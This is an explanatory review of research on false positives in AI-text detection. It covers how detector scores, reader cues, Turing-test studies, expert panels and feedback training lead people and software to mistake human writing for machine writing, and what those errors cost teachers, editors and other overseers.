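# Why human writing is mistaken for machine writing, and what that costs oversight

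## What it means to mistake human writing for machine writing

Large language models are programs that produce fluent prose on request. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known of them, at the end of 2022, teachers, editors and others who receive writing they didn't see being written have had reason to ask whether a person wrote it. Some mistake machine text for human writing, while others make the opposite error, called a false positive, and attribute a person's writing to a machine.

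*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an undergraduate hands in a biology essay that is logical, fluent and perhaps a little too orderly. The instructor pastes it into a detector, software that infers from the finished text alone whether a machine wrote it. A few seconds later, it reports "98% AI-generated". Suppose the assignment forbids AI help and the student says she wrote every word herself. The instructor must then decide what the score shows.

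A score of 98% on an essay means different things depending on which company's detector produced it. Most people would read it as a 98% chance that a machine wrote the essay. GPTZero's figure comes nearest to that reading. It expresses the software's confidence in one label (AI, mixed or human) for the whole text, and the company warns that "100% AI" does not mean that every sentence came from a machine. In Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?*, the percentage is the share of the text that likely came from a language model. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026) also defines it as a share of the text, so 30% on a ten-page paper means that roughly three pages have patterns typical of a model. There may also be a raw score behind the percentage. Pangram 3.1 gives each stretch of text a number from 0 to 1 for the level of AI involvement, and reports its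 confidence separately.

So the instructor's score may mean near-certainty that a machine wrote the essay, or it may mean that the software guessed a machine wrote nearly all of the sentences, with no indication of how certain that guess is. Schnell points out that even a true confidence figure may not hold in a class where few students, or most of them, use AI, because a company may tune its software on a collection that is half human and half machine. A high score can also be wrong. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) recounts that the science blogger Janelle Shane tested excerpts from her own 2019 book in late 2022, and one detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage.

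### Four outcomes

Any yes-or-no judgement about who wrote a text, whether a person or a program makes it, ends in one of four ways.

| | Judged "machine" | Judged "human" |
|---|---|---|
| A machine wrote it | true positive (hit) | false negative (miss) |
| A person wrote it | false positive (false alarm) | true negative |

The true-positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the judge calls machine-written, calculated from the upper row alone. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the judge calls machine-written, calculated from the lower row. Experimenters calculate these rates the same way. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) divides hits by the number of AI targets and false alarms by the number of human targets, though its participants could also answer "not sure", which the table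 has no column for.

The base rate is the share of all texts that are machine-written (the upper row). The positive predictive value is the share of the texts the judge flags as machine-written (the left-hand column) that really are.

An instructor with a flagged essay needs to know the probability that a flagged essay was written by a machine, which is called the positive predictive value. A detector's maker can measure error rates in advance, meaning how often the detector flags human writing and how often it misses machine writing. Calculating the positive predictive value from those rates with Bayes' theorem also requires the base rate, the share of all essays that are machine-written. Where that share is small, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more honest students than dishonest ones.

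The strength of a flag as evidence depends on the detector's likelihood ratio, which is its true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. A flag should change an instructor's opinion a great deal if the ratio is 100 and not at all if it is 1. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT, so every flag was an error. Four simple detectors, which score how predictable a text's words are, flagged between 99.8% and 100% of the documents. Since no detector can catch more than 100% of machine texts, the likelihood ratio of these four cannot exceed about 1.002, and their flags are worthless as evidence of machine writing. Another detector flagged 0.2% of the same documents.

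### Poor discrimination and a lean towards "machine"

A judge may produce false positives because he cannot tell the two kinds of text apart. He may also tell them apart quite well and still answer "machine" whenever he is in doubt. Psychologists separate these faults with signal detection theory, which gives each its own number:

d′ = z(true-positive rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ [z(true-positive rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

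Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well a judge tells human writing from machine writing, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The criterion, c, measures bias. It is zero for a judge who favours neither answer, negative for one who leans towards "machine" and positive for one who leans towards "human".

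A hypothetical reader flags 84% of machine texts and 16% of human ones, which gives her a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a bias (c) of zero. Her department then tells her to catch more cheats, so she starts flagging texts on weaker evidence, and now flags 98% of machine texts and 50% of human ones. Her d′ is still 2, so she distinguishes the texts as well as before, but she now wrongly accuses half of the honest writers. A second reader, with no bias and a d′ of 0.5, flags 60% of machine texts and 40% of human ones. If the first reader requires more evidence, she can return to 16% false positives and still catch 84% of machine texts. If the second reader reduces his false positives to 16% in the same way, he will catch only about 31% of machine texts. Better instructions can correct a reader's bias, but they do little for a reader who can barely tell human and machine writing apart.

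Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, doesn't show how often human writing is mistaken for machine writing. On a set that is half human and half machine, a judge who calls everything human and a judge who calls everything machine-written both score 50%, but the first accuses no one and the second accuses every human writer. As Geng and Poibeau (2025) note in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, 85% accuracy implies 15% error, and those errors could be any mix of human texts judged machine-written and machine texts judged human.

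The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) found that 17 of 30 studies reported no confidence that people detect AI content better than chance. Chance-level accuracy doesn't show how often readers mistake human writing for machine writing, because readers who accuse half of human writers and readers who accuse almost none can both score at chance. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025), who judged social media posts, leaned towards "human". An editor with a flooded inbox may not lean the same way.

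*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes two language models that both missed most machine-written text, but for different reasons. In pilot work, four commercial models judged short German chat messages, and none labelled more than 16% of the machine-written ones as AI. Claude Opus 4.6 nevertheless gave machine-written messages a higher "AI" rating than human ones in 69% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the wording of the prompt, where chance is 50%. Its ratings therefore carried real information, but its answers leaned much too far towards "human". For the small model GPT-5.4-mini, the figure was only 20% to 34%. A lean towards "human" can't explain that result, because it would shift the ratings of all texts alike. The small model usually gave the human message the higher "AI" rating.

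Readers may discriminate poorly because the text carries no trace of its origin, or because they fail to use the traces it does carry. In the first case, where human and machine styles truly overlap, no judge of any kind can do better. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of the second in a test of more than 3,800 people. Each saw pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a model, and some participants had to pick out the model's. Their discrimination (d′) was 1.36 when the model was GPT-4 and 0.77 when it was GPT-5. Yet a simple statistical model, using features such as punctuation and typing errors, still told the GPT-5 answers from the human ones with 92.5% accuracy, so people were missing most of the available evidence. Because every pair contained exactly one machine answer, the study could not measure a tendency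 to suspect all writing of being machine-made.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Is this AI?" can mean at least three things: whether the text resembles machine prose, whether a machine produced it, or whether the claimed author wrote it under the stated conditions.

Detectors classify a text by its resemblance to other texts. Pangram says its detector places a new text on a map by comparing it with known texts, and predicts "human" if it lands in a human-written region. Concluding that a machine wrote a text requires the further assumption that few people write in the machine-like region. Judging a student's conduct requires more facts, such as what help the student had and what the rules allowed. Schnell describes these as increasingly strong inferences, each needing its own evidence, and insists that none follows logically from the one before.

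Whether a text resembles machine prose, whether a machine wrote it, and whether the writer broke the rules are separate questions, and the answer to one doesn't settle the others. A student may write her own essay and still use forbidden help, or she may use a grammar tool that the rules permit. An essay she bought from a human ghostwriter resembles human prose and has a human origin, but it breaks the rules. The instructor's 98% figure is evidence about resemblance and, at best, origin, while the charge the instructor is considering concerns conduct.

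### Mixed provenance

Many texts have both a person and a model as authors, although the table of four outcomes assumes that each text has only one kind of author. The provenance of a text, meaning the history of how it came to be written, is mixed when both contributed to it. For example, someone dictates a letter and software tidies the sentences, or someone writes a report and asks a chatbot to smooth it. Pangram names Grammarly (a grammar checker), smoothing and machine translation as common reasons for an "AI-assisted" result.

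Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, ask separately who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. That gives four cases: human ideas in human prose, AI ideas in AI prose, AI ideas in human prose, and human ideas in AI prose. For the last case, they could not score Pangram's detector against the others, because Pangram and the benchmarks define AI prose differently. The benchmarks count a human text as AI prose after any pass through a model, and in one of them the lightest edit changes a median of 2% of the words. Pangram counts it as AI prose only once the editing crosses a threshold. No authority exists to settle the definition. One that Geng and Poibeau quote covers any text that a machine has "produced, modified, or extended", which taken literally would include a letter whose spelling a machine had corrected.

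On purely human text, the best tools now make very few mistakes. Of 9,687 English documents whose human authorship Desai and colleagues trusted, Pangram 4.1 flagged none and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, flagged one. Detectors flag human writing much more often after a model has lightly edited it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a model refine the wording of 306 research abstracts from 2013 to 2015, none of which Pangram or GPTZero had flagged. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. The prompt asked for better prose and at least some changes, so the editing went beyond correcting punctuation, but the ideas were still the researchers' own. The rate also depends on which model polishes the text. In *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025), detectors flagged on average 46% of the texts polished with the older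 model LLaMA2-7B and 23% of those polished with DeepSeek-V3.

Those flags are false positives under a rule that permits polishing, because the people flagged did nothing wrong, but not under a rule against any machine wording. *SnapJudge* (2026) notes that some conferences let reviewers polish their reviews with a model, and that a detector with only two labels cannot separate a polished text from a generated one. A third label helps only if its users know what to do with it. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and found a low false-positive rate, but the rate rose by an order of magnitude when "mixed" and low-confidence results were also counted as AI use.

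### Ways of finding out, and what the errors cost

People use three methods to try to tell whether a human or a machine wrote a text. They read it and judge by its style and content. They run a detector, which since 2026 may be an ordinary chatbot prompted to do the job. Or they check evidence created when the text was written, such as a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that a model puts into its text), a signed record or a history of drafts.

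Most people who ask whether a text was machine-written are overseers, such as teachers and editors, whose decisions depend on the answer. A grade certifies what a student can do, and a peer review is worth having because a qualified person has read the paper. If machine text goes undetected, the teacher certifies work the student didn't do, and the editor relies on a reading that never took place. Machine text also adds to the amount overseers have to read. According to NPR, the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when it had to close its submission portal temporarily.

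A false positive harms the writer first. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, says an author can lose a contract and a reputation because of one, and Pangram itself lists emotional trauma among the harms. Sally McGraw, who has been a ghostwriter for more than 20 years, told NPR that a prospective client rejected her sample after several detectors flagged it. The client says the reasons were experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and leaves out commas she once would have used, hoping to look human. Neil Clarke, who edits *Clarkesworld*, would limit such harm by having editors keep their suspicions private and reject a doubtful story without ever accusing the writer.

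Desai and colleagues hold that for teachers and prize juries a false accusation is far worse than a miss. That seems right when the main stake is one person's reputation, but it is less obvious when the text is a check on something, such as a review of a paper or a witness's account of what an institution did. Both errors then let a decision go ahead without the human judgement it needed, a miss because no person did the checking and a false accusation because the overseer discarded the work of a person who did.

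## The cues ordinary readers use, and why they fail

People mistook one another for machines decades before ChatGPT. The Loebner contest, which began in 1991, was a yearly version of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Judges exchanged typed messages with partners they couldn't see, and a program did well if they took it for a person. Some of the hidden partners were people, whom the contest called confederates. According to Shah and Henry's *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*, one confederate in the first contest, who had five minutes to talk about Shakespeare, showed more expertise than seemed possible for a human. Mistaking a person's typed conversation for a machine's became known as the confederate effect.

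Judges at the 2003 contest again mistook people for machines. Nine judges chatted for five minutes with each of two human confederates and eight programs, and scored every partner on a scale where 1 meant "definitely a machine" and 4 meant "probably a human". Neither confederate averaged 4. One judge gave the male confederate a 1 and a program called Jabberwock a 4.

Shah and Henry later gave transcripts from that contest to 99 readers, who were either children aged 8 to 12 or undergraduates. Of the 75 who read a conversation with a confederate, 33 (44%) called the confederate a machine. That rate doesn't generalize to human conversation, because the researchers had picked transcripts in which a contest judge had already made a wrong identification. Two children repeated the Shakespeare mistake, one calling the male confederate a machine because he "knows a lot" and the other because he sounded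 "really intelligent".

The readers also had to classify the contest judges. When one judge was talking to the male confederate, 19 of 25 readers thought the judge was the machine, but 19 of 24 thought the same judge was human when talking to Jabberwock. In the three conversations in which both speakers were human, the 75 readers cast 77 votes for "machine". Most of them apparently expected exactly one machine per conversation and voted for whichever speaker seemed less human.

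### Three-party Turing tests

The standard Turing test makes that expectation a rule. A judge chats with two hidden partners at once, knows that one is a person and the other a program, and must say which is which. Whenever the judge takes the program for the human, the judge also takes the human for the program, so the program's win rate is also the false-positive rate, the share of people mistaken for machines. A judge who guesses will misjudge half of the people.

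Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with nearly 500 participants, in work first circulated in 2025 and published in 2026. Dolan (2026) reports the results in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. The researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person immersed in internet culture and slang. After five minutes of chat, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, each time mistaking the real person for the machine. They made the same mistake in 56% of games with Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, which had the same instructions.

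An error rate of 73% is much worse than the 50% expected from guessing, so the judges must have noticed some difference between the two partners and misinterpreted it. In a forced choice like this one, sensitivity (d′) is √2 times z(share correct), so 27% correct gives a d′ of about −0.87.

The rate at which judges mistook people for machines depended heavily on which machine they were compared with. Judges made this mistake in only 36% of games against GPT-4.5 without the persona, though the people came from the same pool. They still made it in 23% of games against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s with almost no grasp of language. Longer conversations didn't remove the problem. In a second study with fifteen-minute chats, judges took the person for the machine in 59% of games against GPT-5, 56% against LLaMa and 17% against ELIZA. These rates don't apply to an editor reading one manuscript,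 who has no second text to compare it with and can't assume a machine was involved.

Judges mostly made small talk, and tended to answer "human" when a partner made minor typing errors, didn't know a topic, or replied directly and informally. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes a person would make. A confederate who typed carefully and knew the subject was at a disadvantage, as in 1991. Student judges did slightly better than judges from an online panel, perhaps because the students could ask about their own campus.

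Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail in Finnish because training data contains far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written standard. In May 2026 they had 36 people each question a hidden person and ChatGPT 5.2. Final verdicts were right in 17 cases, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3, so judges labelled 44% of the humans as the machine. With so few verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to nearly two thirds, but nothing in the result suggests that using Finnish protected people from being mistaken for the machine.

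The study's best evidence is the reasons judges gave for choosing a partner after each question. The researchers sorted 178 of these explanations by the kind of cue and scored each kind from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for chance. Judges who relied on memories, tastes and feelings scored 0.14, and those who relied on what they knew of language models' habits and limits scored 0.29, though the second figure is based on only 24 cases. Judges who relied on language scored −0.35, and half of all judges had relied on it at first. Colloquial Finnish was the worst cue. Judges took it as a sign of a person in 23 cases and were right in only 2.

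In an exchange the paper presents as typical, the partners were asked what advice they would give their ten-year-old selves. The judge decided that the reply with a missing comma and a slangy verb form was the human's, and that the tidier reply, which recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at eighteen, was the machine's.

Language was the most reliable cue in earlier games of this kind, where the impostors were people. Judges had good reason to listen for it, because an outsider who tries to pass as a local usually gets the local way of speaking wrong. Language models have different strengths. Segersven and Henttonen asked ChatGPT itself to draft the instructions for playing a human, and the draft included instructions to use incomplete sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions, and to avoid lists and textbook structure. Bergen's view of the American results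 was that models could seem human but weren't so good at working out how to do it. The Finnish prompt suggests that by 2026 this was no longer much of an obstacle.

### Cues in personal profiles

Most people who wonder whether a machine wrote a text have only the text to go on and can't ask questions, as a judge in a chat can. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports six experiments on this situation, with 4,600 participants. The researchers collected real self-descriptions by Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com, then trained early OpenAI models on tens of thousands of these profiles (GPT-2 for the hosts and a GPT-3 model for the others) and generated new ones. In the three main experiments, each participant read 12 or 16 profiles of at most 90 words, half of them machine-written, and rated each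 on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written".

Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time. Offering a bonus for good scores didn't help, and neither did telling people after each profile whether they had been right. No demographic group did much better than the rest.

Participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing (a kappa of 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Readers who agree without being right must share some misleading cues. Participants most often said they relied on content, such as family and life experience, then grammar and then tone. People aren't always good at reporting why they decided something, so the researchers also fitted two statistical models to the same features of the profiles, one to predict which profiles readers would suspect and the other to predict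 which profiles a machine had written.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers suspected AI | Odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear link |
| Family words | −9% | no clear link |
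| Focus on the past | −6% | no clear link |

Repetition and nonsense were valid signs of machine writing, but readers gave repetition much less weight than it deserved. The cues in the next three rows explain a good part of the false positives. Readers treated long words, unusual word pairs and grammatical errors as signs of a machine, though all three were more common in profiles written by people. One human profile in the study is by a journalist who had interviewed executives at power companies and later edited a publication for the petroleum and fluid-handling trade. It contains almost nothing warm or domestic and much of the vocabulary that readers distrusted. Mentions of family and use of the first person made readers more likely to think a person had written the profile, but neither had a clear connection with who wrote it, so writers who left them out were put at a disadvantage without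 good reason.

Good or bad grammar could make a writer seem like a machine. Some participants said errors suggested a poor AI, others said they suggested a fallible human, and a few said good grammar suggested a human.

Each effect is small, and a model built from all these features predicted readers' answers only 57.6% of the time, but that was still enough to exploit. For three further experiments, Jakesch and colleagues generated a large batch of profiles, scored them with programs that predicted readers' reactions, and kept the fifth that scored as most human. They didn't improve the models that wrote the profiles. Readers rated the selected profiles as human 65.7% of the time, against 51.7% for profiles that people had written. Among freelancers' profiles, the figure for selected text reached 71%. One of these introduces "a mother of three and a grandmother of two" who lives in Iowa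 and loves to tell stories, but it never mentions a trade.

The machine-written profiles did contain signs of their origin. The researchers asked 1,300 other people, who were not looking for AI, whether a profile seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. A crude rule that flagged any profile at least one in three of these people had marked as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time. Their answers were therefore better evidence of AI than the judgments of people who were trying to detect it.

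These models were weak by today's standards, and current ones probably produce much less nonsense and repetition. If so, the two most useful cues in the table have lost value since 2022. Better models don't affect the misleading cues in the same way, because those cues come from what readers imagine a machine would write. The Finnish judges' reliance on slang is a later example.

### How often readers misjudge human text

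Later studies have seldom reported results for human text separately, and where they do, the figures need checking. In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed 403 Japanese adults eight public comments on government policy, one by a person and seven by different AI systems. The paper's discussion says 31.5% recognised the human comment. In its results table, however, 45.2% judged that comment human, 47.9% judged it AI and 6.9% were undecided. The 31.5% figure is the share who thought a person wrote the comment by Claude 3.5. The table is more reliable than the discussion because each of its rows adds up to 403 people.

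Even on the corrected figure, participants answered "AI" slightly more often for the one human comment than for the seven machine comments, which averaged 44%. For OpenAI's o1 model, only 26% answered "AI". Participants were also typically more confident about the human comment than about the others, although nearly half of them got it wrong. They cited phrasing, sentence endings, conjunctions and punctuation as their reasons. Zaitsu and colleagues also trained a classifier on patterns of grammar and function words, and it separated 100 human comments from 350 machine ones with 99.8% accuracy, so the two kinds of comment did differ measurably. But participants saw only one human comment, which the researchers chose because it was short, so the results can't be generalized to all human writing.

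JudgeGPT, an online platform where people rate news items, is larger but provides even less evidence about human text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that people gave human and machine items almost the same ratings of origin. About 98% of the items were machine-written, so perhaps fifty of the 2,318 judgements were of human text. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, since 1,054 people rating at least five items each would have produced more than 5,000 judgements.

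The imbalance also distorts JudgeGPT's apparent findings about who judges well. When nearly all the texts are machine-written, people who answer "machine" more often will score better, even if they can't tell the difference. Loth and colleagues found that people who called themselves familiar with fake news were more accurate (a correlation of 0.35), but suspicion alone could explain that result. A companion paper, *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), found that familiarity went with more suspicion but had almost no relation to accuracy. Readers who are more suspicious but no more accurate are more likely to mistake human writing for machine writing.

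Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, used 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by people. Their 214 participants were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards "human". The abstract doesn't give the false-positive rate, the share of human texts judged to be machine-written, but it must have been somewhat under 41%. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the two error rates average 41%, and the lean towards "human" means that participants mistook machine texts for human ones more often than the reverse. Two automated detectors reached 88% accuracy on the same texts.

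In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, a review covering writing, images and voices, 17 of 30 studies reported no confidence that people beat chance. Text was the hardest of the three to judge. Only two of the review's 24 estimates for text had a confidence interval wholly above 50%. One came from readers of Hungarian stories, who were right 66% of the time. The other came from women who knew their chat partner might be an AI. They were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for women who weren't warned.

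That count makes readers look somewhat worse than the evidence warrants, because the review calculated its intervals from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each rater judged. In one of its studies two raters of application essays were 97% and 99% accurate at spotting machine-written ones. With a sample size of two, the interval around that result stretches down to about 33%, so it counts among the estimates that can't rule out chance. The review also searched a single database, Scopus, and its author screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 records. He didn't pool the results, since the studies differed too much in design, so "around chance" describes a scatter of findings and isn't an estimate of anything in particular. (The review ends by asking whether provenance ought to matter as much as it does.)

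In one study in the review, 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses. They recognised 57% of the machine-written excerpts and 64% of the human ones, so they mistook 36% of the human excerpts for machine writing.

Where a study gives both rates, they yield a likelihood ratio for an ordinary reader's suspicion.

| Readers and texts | Human text suspected | Machine text suspected | Likelihood ratio |
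|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, ordinary machine profiles | 48% | 48% | 1.0 |
| Jakesch and colleagues, profiles selected to seem human | 48% | 34% | 0.7 |
| Zaitsu and colleagues, public comments | 48% | 44% | 0.9 |
| Lecturers in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, thesis excerpts | 36% | 57% | 1.6 |

The figures for the profiles count "not sure" as a suspicious answer, so outright accusations were rarer. For Kalashnikova and colleagues, the ratio is a little over 1.4.

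Suppose a lecturer believes that one thesis in five is machine-written, and a particular thesis then strikes her as AI. If her judgement is as good as that of the German lecturers, she should raise her estimate for that thesis from 20% to about 28%. That might justify a second look, but it is far from enough to justify an accusation. When machine text seems so human that readers suspect it less often than they suspect human writing (a ratio below 1), their suspicion is, if anything, evidence that a person wrote the text.

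### Which way readers lean

In most of these experiments, readers leaned slightly towards "human". In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, they rated 53.8% of profiles "likely" or "definitely" human, though only half or fewer were, and the remaining ratings included "not sure". The participants in *TURING* leaned the same way, as did the German lecturers, who missed 43% of the machine excerpts and wrongly suspected 36% of the human ones. Respondents to the Japanese survey answered "AI" and "human" about equally often, even though machines wrote seven of the eight comments. No study here shows that ordinary readers have a general tendency to answer "machine", and their false positives come mainly from difficulty telling the two kinds of writing apart.

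Averages may hide differences between readers. Loth and colleagues sorted JudgeGPT's participants into "Skeptics", who gave low trust to everything whatever its origin, and "Believers", who gave high trust to everything. The method they used can split almost any set of people into two groups, so the labels are weak evidence that readers fall into two types. Still, if readers do differ like this, whether a person's writing passes as human depends partly on who reads it.

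There were good reasons to expect readers to become less inclined to assume that text is human. Research on deception finds that people believe what others tell them unless something prompts them to doubt it, and Jakesch and colleagues interpreted their 53.8% result as the same habit. Jeff Hancock, one of the three researchers, said in Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023) that there could be more machine text than human text within years, and that this would undermine people's tendency to trust by default. If he was right, readers in 2026 should suspect human writing more often than readers did in 2022.

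The experiments don't show a decline in trust. Participants leaned slightly towards "human" in the 2022 study of profiles and again in *TURING* four years later. The comparison is weak because the studies used different texts, participants and models, and differed in whether "not sure" counted as suspicion. Experiments are also poorly suited to detecting a decline in everyday trust, because every participant knows that some of the texts are machine-written. People who haven't been told to look for machine writing could be growing less trusting without any effect on results like these.

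Readers' reactions to mistakes show a firmer sign of change. In the 2022 profiles, grammatical problems made readers slightly more suspicious. In Jones and Bergen's chats, small typing errors made a partner seem more human, as did the missing comma in Finland. People type more loosely in chats than in profiles, which may account for some of the difference. But the difference also fits a change in how readers picture AI, from clumsy to polished, which moves suspicion from people who write with mistakes to people who write without them.

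Measuring a shift in readers' lean toward guessing human or machine would require repeating the same kind of test over several years and scoring human text separately. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions*, which presented pilot results in July 2026, at least includes the right question: how often people wrongly suspect a human partner of being an AI.

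## Readers who use chatbots daily, and readers given feedback

Ordinary readers in these experiments mistook between a third and a half of human texts for machine writing, partly because they trusted the wrong signs. People who know what machine prose looks like should make this mistake less often. To find such people, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles. Half came from American newspapers and magazines such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and models wrote the other half from the same headlines. The readers saw no headlines and didn't know the articles were paired. For each article, they decided whether a person or a model had written it, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their reasons in a paragraph.

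Nine people read the first 60 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote half of them. Four of the readers had never used chatbots or had used them only for tasks other than writing. The other five, whom Russell and colleagues call experts, regularly used chatbots for writing and editing.

| First round | Four non-experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|
| Machine articles recognised | 56.7% | 92.7% |
| Human articles called machine-written | 51.7% | 4.0% |
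| Average confidence (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.39 |

Elsewhere the paper gives slightly different false-positive rates, 52.5% for the non-experts and 3.3% for the experts. Each difference amounts to a single judgement. The experts' individual scores average 3.3%, so that figure is probably correct.

The experts then read four more rounds of 60 articles without the non-experts. The machine articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the first of these rounds, from GPT-4o with every sentence paraphrased in the second, and from OpenAI's o1-pro in the last two. For the final round, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for and told o1-pro to avoid them. Across all 300 articles, the majority of the five experts was wrong once, when they judged an o1-pro article to be human. The majority never judged a human article to be machine-written, though with 150 human articles, a true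 error rate of up to about 2% could easily have produced the same result.

Individual experts were much less reliable than the panel.

| Expert | Human articles wrongly flagged, all rounds | Human articles wrongly flagged, worst round | Machine articles missed, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 23.3% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 3 | 2% | 6.7% | 40.7% |
| 4 | 6% | 13.3% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

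Expert 2 flagged nine of the 30 human-written articles in the Claude round as machine-written. Expert 2 had never used Claude and relied more than the others on a mental list of words that ChatGPT overuses. Expert 3 treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and so judged most of the o1-pro articles to be human-written, because they used plenty of both. The only article Expert 3 flagged in the last round was written by a person.

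The five experts mistook human articles for machine writing 42 times in total, but no human article was misjudged by three of them, so the majority vote made no false accusations. They looked at different things. One noticed names (63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included someone called Emily or Sarah), another checked whether quotations sounded like speech, and a third followed the flow of the argument. An editor working alone has no colleagues to outvote a mistake. But a panel is slow and expensive, since each expert judged 8 to 12 articles an hour and cost $2.82 an article.

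### How the experts qualified

The first-round scores overstate the experts' ability because that round was also used to select them. Russell and colleagues began with five readers, one of whom did very well. They then found ten more freelancers with a similar background in editing and frequent use of chatbots, and tested them on five articles that had fooled most of the original readers. Five of the ten passed, and four of those scored at least 90% on the full round. So six of the ten failed to qualify despite having the right sort of experience, and anyone with a poor first-round score was excluded.

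The four later rounds are a fairer test. In those rounds, the experts individually caught about 86% of machine articles and wrongly flagged about 6% of human ones, so a machine article was about 14 times as likely to be flagged as a human one (a likelihood ratio of 14). If someone already thought there was a 20% chance that a text was machine-written, a flag from one of these experts would raise that to about 78%, compared with 28% for a flag from a German lecturer. Expert 2 was less reliable in the Claude round, where a flag would have raised it only to 40%.

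The human articles were also unusually easy to recognize as human in one respect, because they were written by professional journalists and corrected by professional editors. Nobody knows how often the same five people would have mistaken the work of a student, or of someone writing in a second language, for machine writing.

### What the experts knew

The non-experts treated any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI. They also attributed neutral-toned text to AI, which caused many of their false positives. Uncommon words and neutral reporting are common in magazine journalism, so these readers were counting normal features of professional writing as evidence of AI. The experts knew that machines are more likely than people to write grammatical sentences, while the non-experts believed the opposite.

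The experts distrusted particular words, such as "testament" and "crucial", rather than fancy words in general, as the non-experts did. More than half of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. This is a better cue, but it also misled them. When they wrongly flagged human articles, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used one of the suspect words. The list the researchers compiled from the experts' clues contains "tapestry" and "delve", but also common words that are hard to avoid, such as "community", "health" and "support".

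Frequent chatbot use doesn't seem to be enough to teach people to tell human writing from machine writing. One of the four non-experts worked in finance and used chatbots every day. Knowing the subject isn't enough either. In the studies that *Is it Cake or is it AI?* collects, oral surgeons judging manuscripts in their own field were right 54% of the time, readers on a medical school's admissions committee 56% and trainee teachers 49.9%. University language instructors recognised only 28% of machine translations.

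The experts probably stand out because they spend their working days correcting text they know a machine wrote, which gives them a steady supply of labelled examples that surgeons and admissions readers don't have. This is only a guess based on five people, but researchers can test it by giving labelled examples to people who have had no such practice.

### Learning from feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, ran that test in Czech. They took texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs, gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each and told it to continue in the same style. They cut the model's continuation and the real one to about 100 words each, removed the formatting and showed the two side by side. Each of 254 native speakers, most of them young and university-educated, saw 17 such pairs. Participants chose the text they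 thought was human, said which was easier to read, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. One group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the other saw no results until the end.

People without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and people with it 65.1%. As in the three-party Turing test, every wrong answer attributes a person's text to the machine, so feedback cut the share of human texts misjudged from 44.6% to 34.9%. The odds of a right answer rose by about 5% with each further pair in the feedback group, but didn't rise in the other group. The improvement therefore looks like learning, and there is no sign that it stopped within the 17 pairs.

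Participants given feedback learned, in part, to drop bad assumptions. Participants tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, though they found the human text easier in only about 30% of pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption but didn't remove it. People without feedback also expected machine prose to be formal and tightly connected, like an administrative or scientific text. That belief is sometimes right, but it makes people who write minutes or abstracts for a living more likely to be mistaken for machines. A few people were wrong again and again, presumably because they kept applying a mistaken rule, and all of them were in the group without feedback.

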